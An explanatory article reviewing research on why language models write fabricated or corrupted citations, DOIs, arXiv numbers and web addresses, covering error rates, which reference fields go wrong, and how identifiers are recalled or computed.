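# Why language models write well-formed references to things that do not exist

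## What a fabricated reference is

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes write correctly formatted citations, complete with authors, title, journal, volume and page numbers, for works that do not exist. They do the same with web addresses and with identifiers such as the DOI, the permanent code that publishers register for an article. A *reference* is any string that is supposed to point to one particular thing, called its *referent*, and a *fabricated reference* is one that has no referent.

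Niimi (2026) gives an example of a fabricated reference in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*. Niimi asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that sorts customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model cited a 2010 article by Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" (CLV is customer lifetime value). It placed the article in the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*, volume 12, issue 1, pages 1 to 10.

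The article does not exist, but many of its parts do. Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan are real co-authors of a 2007 article on the emotions behind product preferences, though GPT-4.1 gave both of them the wrong initials. "RFM and CLV: Using" opens the title of a 2005 article by Fader, Hardie and Lee, which continues with "iso-value curves". The journal is also real, but the rest of the title and the numbers are invented. Niimi infers that the model combined several genuine records. This is plausible but unconfirmed, because we can't tell from the output alone which texts the surnames came from.

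The RFM citation is a *blended reference*, a fabricated reference that combines parts of several real ones (some papers call this a "chimera"). Other fabricated references contain few details specific enough to have come from a real one. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reproduces one, found in a published conference paper, that lists its authors as "Y. Zhang and Others" and has an identifier ending in 12345.

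A *corrupted reference*, by contrast, describes a recognisable real work but gets some of the details wrong. For example, GPT-4.1 gave Niimi the correct title of a famous 2020 paper on retrieval-augmented generation, but dated it 2023 and listed it in a journal instead of a conference's proceedings. Niimi's sample had 100 citations, five for each of twenty topics in computer science. Of these, 68 were corrupted, 17 were fabricated and 15 were entirely correct.

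Whether a flawed reference counts as corrupted or fabricated depends on how much error the checker tolerates, so fabrication rates are comparable only between studies with comparable rules. One of Niimi's 100 citations has an author list close to that of Ian Goodfellow's papers on generative adversarial networks, a real journal that published one of them, and the title "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", which none of them has. Niimi scores it as a corrupted version of the journal article, yet explains it as a merger of several similar records. Sakai and colleagues would reject a citation if two key attributes, such as title and authors, match no reliable source, even when a similar paper exists. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, check only the title and call a reference fabricated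 when they find no paper with that title.

Two other faults resemble fabrication. A web address may be dead because the page no longer exists. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, look up dead addresses in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and count an address as invented only if the archive has never held a copy. A writer, human or machine, may also cite a real work for a claim that the work does not make. Every field of that citation can be correct, so somebody has to read the work to catch the fault, because a database lookup will not. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, consider this fault more widespread than fabrication and harder to detect.

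### How a model writes a reference

A language model works on *tokens*, short pieces of text such as a common word, a fragment of a rare surname or a few digits. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole citation is the product of these steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

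where each x is a token and the bar means "given".

No step in this procedure involves looking up a work. Niimi's prompt asked for author, year, title and journal in that order, so GPT-4.1 wrote four surnames before any of the title. Each choice narrowed the next. After "RFM and CLV", a marketing journal is likely. After "12(1)", a page range starting at 1 is likely, because the first issue of a volume usually starts on that page.

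A language model processes tokens through a stack of *layers*, several dozen in a large model. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers, often thousands of them, and every layer revises that list using the lists of earlier tokens. The list for one token at one layer is a *hidden state*. The model uses the final hidden state to compute the probabilities for the next token. If a model carries some trace of whether a paper appeared in its training data, researchers would expect to find it in the hidden states.

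Language models are trained in two stages. The first produces a *base model*, which has learned only to predict text, from a very large collection of web pages, books and articles. Given the start of a bibliography, it will write more entries. The second stage, *post-training*, turns the base model into an assistant using example answers, people's preferences between answers, or rewards. An assistant answers *from memory* when it has neither search nor supplied documents and must rely on what it learned in training.

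What they left may or may not include the work in question. *Recall* means producing a detail the model stored about this particular item in training. *Pattern completion* means producing a detail typical for its place, without stored knowledge of the item. The same next-token procedure produces both, and they look the same on the page. GPT-4.1 reproduced the long name of a marketing journal almost exactly, so it had surely stored the name. It cannot have recalled that the RFM article appeared there, because the article does not exist.

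Correct details can also mislead, because the model may have guessed them. A model that hasn't stored where a machine-learning paper appeared can name the field's biggest conference and will often be right. One correct detail is therefore weak evidence of recall. To distinguish recall from pattern completion, researchers need to compare many references or look inside the model.

Researchers usually look inside a model with a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a hidden state and returns a score for one property, such as whether a reference is fabricated. They train the probe on references they have already checked and test it on others. They mostly report its *AUROC* (some write AUC), the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. With an AUROC of 0.8, a probe given one fabricated and one real reference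 will score the fabricated one higher four times out of five.

A high AUROC can be less useful than it sounds, because AUROC doesn't account for how rare the positive cases are. Suppose that 1% of references are fabricated, and that a probe flags 80% of those but also 20% of the real ones. Among 10,000 references, it would flag 80 fabricated ones and 1,980 real ones.

### Why references suit this research

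Most false statements by language models are hard to study. Someone has to extract a claim from running text, find evidence and judge the claim against it, and if another language model does the judging, its errors affect the result. Citations avoid most of these problems because, as Zhao and colleagues put it, a cited reference "exists or it does not." Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, add that checking whether a reference exists doesn't require judging the cited work's merit or its relevance to the text.

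The fixed form of a citation also helps, because a program can compare each *field* (authors, title, venue, year, DOI) with a database record. A single citation may thus show recall in one field and pattern completion in the next. Real and fabricated citations also look alike, so a probe has fewer superficial differences to use than in ordinary prose.

A database can prove that a work exists, but a failed search only makes it likely that the work doesn't exist, since small journals and works in other languages are often missing from the indexes. The indexes are also getting worse. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar that match no publication and appear only because other papers cite them.

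### How common fabricated references are

The best-known figures are now out of date. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and Errors in the Bibliographic Citations Generated by ChatGPT*, had ChatGPT write short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. 55% of the citations from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were fabricated.

The largest count for the published record is the audit by Zhao and colleagues, which covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They searched for each title in an index built from two scholarly databases and matched 95.1% of the references. A small language model then removed strings that were probably not academic references, such as news items, and a second pass with cleaner titles reduced the unmatched share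 to 1.54%. They then searched for the remaining references on Google Scholar.

Some references failed to match long before chatbots existed, because of typing errors, garbled files or obscure sources. The rate of such failures held steady until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues use that rate as a baseline and count only the excess as fabricated. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. They estimate that the four collections together gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025, assuming the trend through August continued to December.

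They call this estimate conservative mainly because the method misses some fabricated references. It tests only whether the title exists, so a real title with invented authors passes, and it tolerates differences in spelling and format. In Google Scholar, a title also counts as real if several papers have cited it, so a fabricated title that others have copied can pass. The four collections also contain only a fraction of the scientific literature.

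However, the six-digit total is partly extrapolated from a sample. Nearly two thirds of the excess in August 2025 comes from PubMed Central, where the audit covered a random tenth of recent papers. The excess also doesn't establish its own cause. The evidence that language models are responsible is the timing and a correlation of 0.44, across arXiv's subfields, between the estimated use of such models in writing and the rate of hallucinated citations. That is decent evidence, and there is no other obvious explanation for such a sudden rise.

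Studies that checked suspicious references by hand found the same rise. Bienz and colleagues found no untraceable citations in the 2021 proceedings of four computing conferences, but 38 in the 2025 proceedings. At three large conferences on language processing, Sakai and colleagues counted 20 papers with a hallucinated citation in 2024 and 275 in 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Hua and Barbre, 2026) reports 17 such references at a computing education symposium in 2026, up from 3 the year before. These counts don't measure how often models fabricate references, because they include only those that remained after any checking by authors and reviewers. Sakai and colleagues also warn that some authors may have copied a bad entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager.

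The newest figures for the models themselves seem to conflict. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) sent Walters and Wilder's prompts to current models and published the results on November 2, 2026. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated a citation, though some other models still did. Queen and Zou class the 2023 finding as "expired", meaning their trend line across models has dropped to a fifth of the original effect or less. In a commentary on their work, also titled *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) reads the charts as showing frontier models at or near zero.

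Topaz and colleagues tested 26 models without web search in April and July 2026 and classed 55.4% of all responses as fabricated. Among the five models released that year, the rate was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer about half the time, and 21.3% of the references it did supply were fabricated.

Much of the gap probably comes from the task. A model that writes a literature review can cite whatever it has stored best. Topaz and colleagues removed one reference from a biomedical passage and asked for that reference and its identifier. In 50 of their 69 passages, the missing reference was itself a fabrication that had been published, so there may have been no obvious real work to supply. Their newest model also dates from May 2026, while Queen and Zou's models run to September. Frontier models seem to have largely stopped inventing references when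 they can choose what to cite, but may still do so when a prompt demands one for a particular place in a text.

A model with access to sources can copy a reference instead of producing it from memory. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose from a list of records, and at most 1.2% of any model's citations matched nothing on the list. The figure was zero for GPT-5 and 0.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. Live search has been less reliable. Rao and colleagues tested ten somewhat older models and research agents with search, and found that between 3% and 13% of the web addresses cited had probably never existed. Later systems appear to keep closer to what they retrieve. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) traces 92.7% of GPT-4o's citations in ChatGPT to its search results, and 98.5% of GPT-5's. The remaining 1.5% are not necessarily fabricated.

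## Which parts of a reference come out wrong

Counts of fabricated references leave out corrupted ones, which are more common. Researchers have to check each field of a corrupted reference separately to see where the errors are.

In a 2026 experiment, nine language models wrote 108,000 references from memory, and all nine got author names wrong far more often than any other field. Each model produced lists of five, ten and fifteen references on fifty computer science topics, in eight citation styles. The researchers checked each field against OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works, and then by web search. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was typical. In a sample of about 100 references on ten of the topics, it got 76.3% of titles right, 54.6% of DOIs, 48.5% of years, 41.2% of venues and only 17.5% of author lists.

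The first two references in a list were the most reliable. The error rate jumped at the third and then stayed roughly level. The researchers think that models first list the works they have stored best, which is plausible because a model asked for papers on a topic will tend to begin with the famous ones. Longer lists have a lower average accuracy because the first two references make up 40% of a list of five but only 13% of a list of fifteen. In Qwen2.5-32B, this drop was small compared with the differences between topics, with title accuracy ranging from nearly zero to over 90% depending on the topic.

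Citation style had no statistically significant effect on any field, and the gap between the best and worst styles was always under four percentage points. An effect was plausible because each field influences the next and styles differ in, for example, where they put the year. The result suggests that errors depend on what the model has stored and hardly at all on the format. But at least one model, Qwen2.5-32B, returned its references as JSON, a data format that labels each field, so the styles may have changed its output less than they would change an ordinary bibliography.

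These accuracies are low by current standards. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the title, abstract and other details of 1,000 published papers and asked for twenty relevant references for each, without search. The title, authors, year and any DOI or arXiv number were all judged correct in 61.5% of the references at low reasoning effort and 71.7% at high. The test for authors was lenient, because a list passed if it was at least 50% similar to the real one, by a measure that tolerates missing names.

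### A puzzle about DOIs

Across all fifty topics, Qwen2.5-32B got 53.5% of its DOIs right but only 40.2% of its titles. One would expect the reverse, because a title consists of ordinary words and appears wherever people discuss the paper, while a DOI appears mainly in reference lists and databases, and one wrong digit makes it wrong. If both percentages cover the same references, at least 13.3% of them had a correct DOI but an incorrect title.

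Scoring could produce this result if, for example, a checker accepted any DOI that leads to a real work, even the wrong one. In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Boudourides (2026) asked GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for the details of 50 publications. All 12 DOIs it supplied were incorrect, but four led to the records of other works and would have passed such a check.

Strict title matching would have the same effect. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked three models with web search for the BibTeX entries of 931 papers. BibTeX is a format that stores each field of a reference under its own label. The prompts contained the full title, so the models only had to copy it, yet 19.4% of the titles failed the test, mostly because of small formatting differences. A third possibility is that the model left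 out the DOI for works it had learned less well. If the checker skipped those references, the DOI percentage would cover only the easier ones.

The sample of ten topics adds to the suspicion. In that sample, titles were correct much more often than DOIs, as one would expect. The researchers attribute the differences between the sample and the full set to the choice of topics. That explanation would be more convincing if both figures differed substantially, but the title figure is 36 points higher in the sample and the DOI figure is only one point higher.

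Earlier results also make it unlikely that models generally store DOIs better than titles. Rao and Callison-Burch review a 2024 test by Chelli and colleagues in which chatbots produced references for medical reviews. Among the references that passed as real, more than 96% of titles and journal names were correct, but only 16% to 20% of DOIs were. The percentages for Qwen2.5-32B can't show which of the three explanations is right, so they are poor evidence about memory.

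### Whether authors are the hardest field

Niimi's results for GPT-4.1 seem to contradict the finding that authors come out worst. Niimi took the 68 corrupted references from the sample of 100, marked seven fields in each as right or wrong, and compared the marks with the paper's citation count. Titles and first authors improved earliest, and their accuracy rose steadily with citation count (correlations of 0.60 and 0.50). Co-authors and journal names were nearly always wrong for less cited papers and began to improve only at around 1,000 citations. Volume and page numbers stayed unreliable even for famous papers. The accuracy of the year was unrelated to citation count (correlation of 0.04).

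Much of the conflict between Niimi's results and those of the nine-model experiment comes from how each scored authors. Niimi scored the first author separately, accepting a matching surname and initials, and counted the co-authors as right only if all the names the model gave matched the real list. The nine-model experiment treated the whole author list as a single field. Niimi's result for co-authors, who were nearly always wrong outside the best-known papers, is therefore close to that experiment's result.

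A longer list of names gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model got each name right 70% of the time, independently of the others, it would get a list of five names entirely right only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17).

The error that spoils a reference can also be trivial. When GPT-4.1 cited the 2020 paper on retrieval-augmented generation for Niimi, it listed seven people who all wrote the paper. But it ended the shortened list with Riedel, the second-to-last author, instead of Kiela, the last. The reference passes a test of the first author but fails a strict test of the whole list.

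Rao and Callison-Burch measured the effect of the scoring rule by applying several rules to the same entries. They found that 90.7% of the author fields were correct when only the first author's surname had to match, and 79.6% when every surname did. Of the 310 entries that failed only the stricter test, a third had shortened lists and 27% differed only in how a name was written, for example in the encoding of an accent. Another 17% had extra authors, and the remaining 23% had largely different names. Also requiring the right order made almost no difference.

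A drop of 11 points would not by itself turn one of the best fields into the worst. But this test probably understates the effect for models that answer from memory, because the prompt named the first author and a search could supply the others. Niimi's results suggest a much larger gap between first authors and co-authors when a model has neither the first author's name nor search. Scoring full author lists is probably the main reason for the conflict, though nobody has tested this by rescoring the 108,000 references by first author alone.

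The nine-model experiment measures how often a field is right on average, whereas Niimi measures how quickly a field improves as papers become better known. A field can improve early and still be wrong more often than another. Niimi also decided whether a paper existed mainly by its title, so references with badly wrong titles were usually counted as fabricated and left out of the analysis, which favours titles over every other field.

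Niimi's claim that models hardly learn publication years has weaker support. Niimi suggests that GPT-4.1 estimates a plausible year from the period when research on the topic was most active. But the prompt asked for "recent" papers and included a sample record dated 2023, so GPT-4.1 may have followed the prompt instead. The four references that Niimi prints as typical errors are all dated 2023, although the real papers date from 2020 to 2022. The analysis also leaves out the 15 references that were entirely correct, including the year, and several of these are to famous papers.

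Other evidence is more favourable, and suggests that years are error-prone but not unusually so. Boudourides found that GPT-4.1-mini usually gave the right year but never the right DOI. In Walters and Wilder's 2023 test, GPT-4 got the date wrong in 16% of its references to real works, about as often as it got the volume, issue or page numbers wrong (13%).

### Invention and distortion

A reference with one wrong field and a reference to nothing at all may have different causes, so it matters which is more common. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, audited 69,557 citations from ten commercial models, mostly small or medium-sized ones. For each citation, a program looked for the closest record in three databases and scored the match out of 100:

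score = 60 × (title similarity) + 20 × (author overlap) + 20 × (year agreement)

Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. The program confirmed citations that scored 80 or more. It flagged the other 29,028, or 41.7% of the total, and Naser sorted these by score. The last column, which gives shares of all citations, is calculated from Naser's counts.

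| Type of flagged citation | Score | Share of flagged citations | Share of all citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably real | 65–79 | 58.3% | 24% |
| Near miss | 50–64 | 31% | 13% |
| Distant blend | 30–49 | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| Outright invention | below 30 | 6.0% | 2.5% |

Naser concludes that models mostly distort real references and seldom invent new ones. The first row is good evidence for this. Naser had GPT-4.1-mini check 75 of the "probably real" citations using web search, and it found 71 of the works. So more than half of the citations the audit counts as hallucinated probably refer to real works. Of 75 citations with lower scores, 8 also turned out to be real.

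The audit also misses many distortions. A citation with the right title and authors but the wrong year scores exactly 80 and passes. The score doesn't include journals or DOIs. If Naser had checked every field, the number of corrupted references would have been higher.

The lower rows are harder to interpret, because the score measures how closely a citation resembles one particular record. For example, the title of GPT-4.1's invented article on RFM analysis shares six words with the title of the real article by Fader, Hardie and Lee, out of fourteen or fifteen distinct words in the two titles, but the authors and year are different. It would score about 25 against that article, which makes it an outright invention on Naser's scale, although it probably combines pieces of several real records. Conversely, databases with hundreds of millions of records contain so many titles made of stock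 phrases that an invented title can resemble one by chance and be scored as a near miss.

The overall rate of 41.7% also doesn't measure memory alone, because it seems to include answers to prompts in which Naser supplied a list of real papers and asked the model to choose five. When models had to recall papers themselves, the program flagged 55.0% of citations if the prompt asked for "seminal" work and 74.1% if it asked for recent work.

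Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, had a different mix of errors. Distant blends made up 37% of the flagged citations from GPT-5-mini and 29% of those from GPT-5-nano, against 1% to 3% for nearly every other model. They also made up a larger share of everything the two models cited, about 4% for GPT-5-mini and 7% for GPT-5-nano, compared with less than 2% for nearly all the others. So although both models had relatively few flagged citations, a drop in milder errors can't fully explain the difference. Naser suggests that these models fail through a different mechanism, in which real work only loosely inspires the citation. The scores are consistent with this but can't test it, because they describe the finished citation and not how the model produced it.

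Naser also trained a classifier to recognise flagged citations from their text alone. It reached an AUROC of 0.876, and 0.834 on average when tested on a model whose citations it had not seen in training. Flagged citations had slightly fewer authors (1.81 on average against 2.07), and far fewer of them used "et al." (5% against 22%). But the classifier may have partly learned which citations match databases poorly, rather than how to spot fabricated ones, because most of the flagged citations are probably real and the program had flagged them partly on author overlap and year.

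Stronger models also distort references to real works more often than they invent works. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (Niimi, 2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics, once with step-by-step reasoning and once with little or none. Of the 1,000 references, 587 were correct, 321 were corrupted and 92 were fabricated. Corrupted references outnumbered fabricated ones in all four conditions. Mobini and colleagues found similar results for GPT-5.5. At low reasoning effort, 78.3% of its references matched a real work by title and authors, but only 61.5% were right in every detail checked. The gap of about 17 percentage points comes mostly from wrong years and identifiers. Another 12.4% did not match any work closely enough to count as even a possible match, though some of those may exist.

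A corrupted reference usually means that the model had stored something about the work, most often its title, and filled in the rest by pattern completion. But a wrong field doesn't prove that the model lacked the right answer. Niimi's prompt required journal articles on topics where most of the important papers appear at conferences. Without reasoning, the models mostly ignored this condition and cited conference papers or preprints. With reasoning, they met it more often, partly by presenting conference papers as journal articles. The share of references with this error rose from 2.8% to 9.2% for GPT-5.2 and from 4.4% to 10.0% for Gemini.

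One model moved a well-known 2021 paper on forecasting, "Autoformer", from the conference NeurIPS to a journal of the engineering association IEEE, and added a matching volume, issue and page numbers. Niimi argues that the model must have memorised the real venue, because so many works cite the paper. This is likely but untested, since the experiment did not include a separate question about the venue. If Niimi is right, some errors in the venue field come from the request and not from a gap in memory.

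### Errors that occur together

If a model stored each reference as a unit, the fields of a reference would tend to be right or wrong together. Rao and Callison-Burch checked for this pattern in 2,793 BibTeX entries from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models could search online, so the results reflect both what they remembered and what they found. The first author was correct in 91.1% of the entries, the year in 88.3% and the venue in 87.6%. The least accurate fields were page numbers (77.5%), DOIs (75.5%) and issue numbers (72.0%). Only 50.9% of entries were correct in every field.

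Some errors almost always came with others. When the venue was wrong, the DOI was wrong in 98% of cases. When the year was wrong, the venue was wrong in 87%. When the author was wrong, the title was wrong in 71%, but when the title was wrong, the author was wrong in only 33%.

Rao and Callison-Burch take the last pair of figures as a sign of two kinds of failure. In one, the model retrieves a different paper, so that everything is wrong at once. In the other, a single field has a small error. The asymmetry on its own doesn't show this, because it follows from how common the two errors are. By the definition of conditional probability,

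P(title wrong | author wrong) / P(author wrong | title wrong) = P(title wrong) / P(author wrong)

Titles were wrong in 19.4% of entries and authors in 8.9%. Both were wrong in about 6% of entries, nearly four times the share expected if the errors were independent, so the two kinds of error are linked. Of the entries with wrong authors, 71% also had a wrong title, while only 33% of those with a wrong title also had wrong authors. That gap arises because title errors were 2.2 times as common as author errors.

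Retrieving the wrong paper explains few of these errors. Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the 1,372 entries that contained an error, and 65.2% had only one or two wrong fields. Only 14 entries (1.0%) had three or more fields from a different paper. The remaining 33.7% had at least three wrong fields but did not fit that pattern.

Omission better explains many of the linked errors. Across all entries, 10.1% of the fields were missing, while 1.8% were invented and 1.0% came from another work. A model that has not found a paper's published version may leave out the venue, DOI and page numbers together. Citing the preprint of a conference paper also produces several errors at once, because the preprint has a different venue and DOI, and often a different year.

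Some fields also lost more accuracy than others when a model could not rely on memory. For highly cited papers published between 2010 and 2022, 97.3% of first authors and 93.2% of page numbers were correct. For papers from 2025 and 2026, most of them too new for the models to have learned, the figures were 79.8% and 41.4%. A smaller drop for first authors would be expected, because the prompt contained them. It did not contain the page numbers, and search often failed to supply them. Rao and Callison-Burch think that models often find the right paper and then write some of its details from memory, but the companies' search tools don't show which details a model copied.

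The kind of error determines how easily a database can repair it. Rao and Callison-Burch looked up each paper in bibliographic databases and had the model revise its entry against the record. This raised the share of entirely correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%. The revisions fully repaired 57.9% of the entries with one or two wrong fields, but only 2 of the 14 in which the model had described a different paper.

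## Identifiers and web addresses: what can be computed and what must be remembered

A model can use rules to work out some details of a reference correctly from others, without having stored them. Most identifiers and web addresses contain both these details and arbitrary ones, which a model can only remember or guess.

The preprint server arXiv gives each paper a number, such as 2305.18248 for a paper by Agrawal and colleagues on whether language models can detect their own made-up references. The first four digits are the year and month the paper reached arXiv, May 2023. The last five are a serial number that restarts at 00001 every month. A model that has stored the date can work out 2305, but it can't derive 18248 from the paper's title, authors or subject.

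We can measure this gap in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, and a choice among N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits. With about 20,000 submissions a month, as in 2023, the serial number carries

log₂ 20,000 ≈ 14.3 bits

that only memory can supply. A model that has stored the month but not the number has a 1 in 20,000 chance of guessing it.

Identifiers for newer papers are slightly harder to remember. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) gives 42,152 for October. Doubling the number of papers adds one bit, so a serial number from autumn 2026 carries about 15.3 bits.

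These figures assume that all serial numbers are equally likely. A model that had stored the exact day could narrow the range, because the numbers rise through the month, but citations rarely include the day. In 2023 about 1,000 papers arrived per working day, so knowing the day would leave about 10 bits of uncertainty.

A model can get even the first four digits wrong. Rao and colleagues date the Agrawal paper March 2024 in their reference list, presumably because they used a revised version. A model that worked from that date would start the number with 2403.

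A DOI consists of a prefix, which belongs to the publisher, and a suffix, which the publisher can choose freely. Publishers choose suffixes in very different ways. The table shows how much of each of five real DOIs a model could work out if it had already written the rest of the citation correctly and had learned the publisher's conventions.

| DOI | Follows from the rest of the citation | Left to memory |
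|---|---|---|
| 10.48550/arXiv.2305.18248 | Everything, if the citation includes the arXiv number | Nothing |
| 10.2196/54345 | Everything, if the citation includes the article number, e54345 | Nothing |
| 10.18653/v1/2024.acl-long.641 | Publisher, conference, year and type of paper | 641 |
| 10.1038/s41598-023-41032-5 | Publisher, journal and year | 41032-5 |
| 10.1145/3571730 | Publisher | 3571730 |

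A three-digit number carries at most about 10 bits of information, and a seven-digit number at most about 23. So a model's accuracy on DOIs should depend partly on which publishers it cites, as well as on how well known the papers are.

The second DOI in the table also shows how one mistake can spread. It belongs to an article in a medical informatics journal that puts the article number in the citation, the DOI and the web address. A model that gets the number wrong in the citation will probably repeat the mistake in the other two, and the reference will look sound because all three agree.

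PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, gives each record a serial number with no internal structure. It holds roughly 40 million records, so a number carries about 25 bits. Knowing the year of publication narrows the range, but PubMed adds well over a million records each year, so about 20 bits remain.

Web addresses for news articles depend less on numbers. Many end in a *slug*, a few words that describe the page. The Times Higher Education article has the slug "submissions-preprint-server-keep-rising-despite-author-cap", which is the headline without the word "to". A model could compute it from the headline and the site's usual format for slugs. But the page also has a second title, for browsers and search engines, with "arXiv" in place of "preprint server", and applying the same rule to that title gives the wrong address.

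The date in the address of Boboris's post, October 1, 2026, follows a rule. The slug, "updated-rate-limit-policy", is the last four of the title's eleven words. A model that had stored the full title would still have to remember or guess which words are in the slug.

### Where a wrong guess leads

A wrong guess may lead to an unrelated item or to nothing, depending on how many of the possible identifiers are in use. If a model picked a five-digit arXiv serial number at random, it would match a real paper about 21% of the time for September 2024 and 40% of the time for September 2026. A model that has learned how high the numbers usually run will match real papers much more often. For example, almost any serial number up to 18248 leads to a real paper when placed after 2305, the prefix for May 2023.

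PubMed numbers are similarly dense, so a wrong one usually leads to a real article on something else. Slugs are sparse. Nearly all possible strings of words are unused, so one wrong word usually leads to an error page. DOIs fall in between, and only some of GPT-4.1-mini's wrong DOIs led to other works.

A program that only checks whether an identifier leads somewhere will therefore catch most invented news addresses but miss most invented arXiv numbers. To catch those too, it has to compare the title it finds with the title in the citation. Researchers studying hidden states will also train their probe on many wrong labels if they label references as real whenever the identifier works.

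### A year computed from a volume number

Researchers at Anthropic found a case of a model computing part of a citation. They broke down the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, into *features*, which are directions in that activity that they could tie to recognisable concepts. They then traced how active features influenced each other and the next token.

In one study, a language model added 36 and 59 using two paths at once. One path estimated the size of the answer. The other worked out the last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. This feature makes answers ending in 5 more likely, and together the two paths give 95.

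The researchers then looked for other texts that activated the same feature. They found it in astronomical tables, in a spreadsheet of costs and in lists of citations. One citation was to an article by K. Whang and others in the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, page 837, 1995. *Polymer* began in 1960 and at that time published one volume a year, so

year = 1959 + volume = 1959 + 36 = 1995

When the model predicted the year, five features from the simple sums were active. They combined with two groups of features about the journal's age, one for journals founded around 1960 and one for those founded in years ending in 0.

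To test whether the addition feature affected the answer, the researchers suppressed it. This changed the predicted year, mostly through the feature's effect on later features. They also replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that both end in 9. Since 9 + 9 = 18, the answer should then end in 8, and the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

The model may also have stored the Whang article, but it doesn't seem to have relied on that. If it had recalled the year from the article, swapping an addition feature should have made little difference. It needed the journal's founding date, a single fact that gives the year of every article as long as the journal publishes one volume a year.

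The same computation would presumably work for an article that doesn't exist. A model that invented an article in volume 36 of *Polymer* could still give the correct year for that volume, 1995. A year that fits the volume is therefore weak evidence that a paper is real.

We don't know how often models do this. The researchers traced one citation in one model, and they did not establish how the model detects that addition is needed. The *Polymer* citation also gave the volume before the year. Many citation styles put the year first, so a model would have to work out the volume from the year, which the experiment did not cover.

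### Invented web addresses

Models with search can copy an address instead of remembering or computing it, but they don't always do so. Rao and colleagues examined existing answers from ten systems to 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Eight were models with ordinary search, and two were "deep research" agents, which search and read in many steps before writing a long report. The table shows the share of addresses that did not work, and the share that also had no copy in the Wayback Machine and so had probably never existed.

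| System | Addresses | Dead | Probably invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
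| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

The four GPT models produced about 110 dead addresses, and the archive had no copy of any of them. It did have copies of more than half of the dead addresses from the two Claude models. If the GPT models had copied all their addresses from search results, at least a few of the dead ones should have been old pages with archived copies. Rao and colleagues infer that the GPT models wrote some addresses without relying on search results. This is plausible, though the samples are small and the companies don't reveal how their search tools work.

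They also take dead but archived addresses as a sign that a model searched and received an outdated result. But a model that had memorised the address of a page since deleted would produce the same kind of address. The test can separate invented addresses from formerly real ones, but it can't show whether the model copied a real address from a search result or remembered it from training.

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent addresses more often than models with ordinary search (10.7% against 4.8%). This gap comes entirely from Google's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than every ordinary search model except the two from Anthropic. They suggest that an agent may blend the patterns of several addresses it has retrieved, and that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, but they couldn't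 check either idea from outside the systems.

They describe their rates as conservative lower bounds, which is doubtful because the test errs in both directions and nobody has measured which error is larger. The test counts a real page as invented if the page has gone offline and the archive never visited it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* uses a similar test and accepts that addresses without an archived copy are only "likely, rather than definitively, hallucinated." The test also misses every invented address that happens to work, such as an arXiv address with the wrong serial number that opens a real paper.

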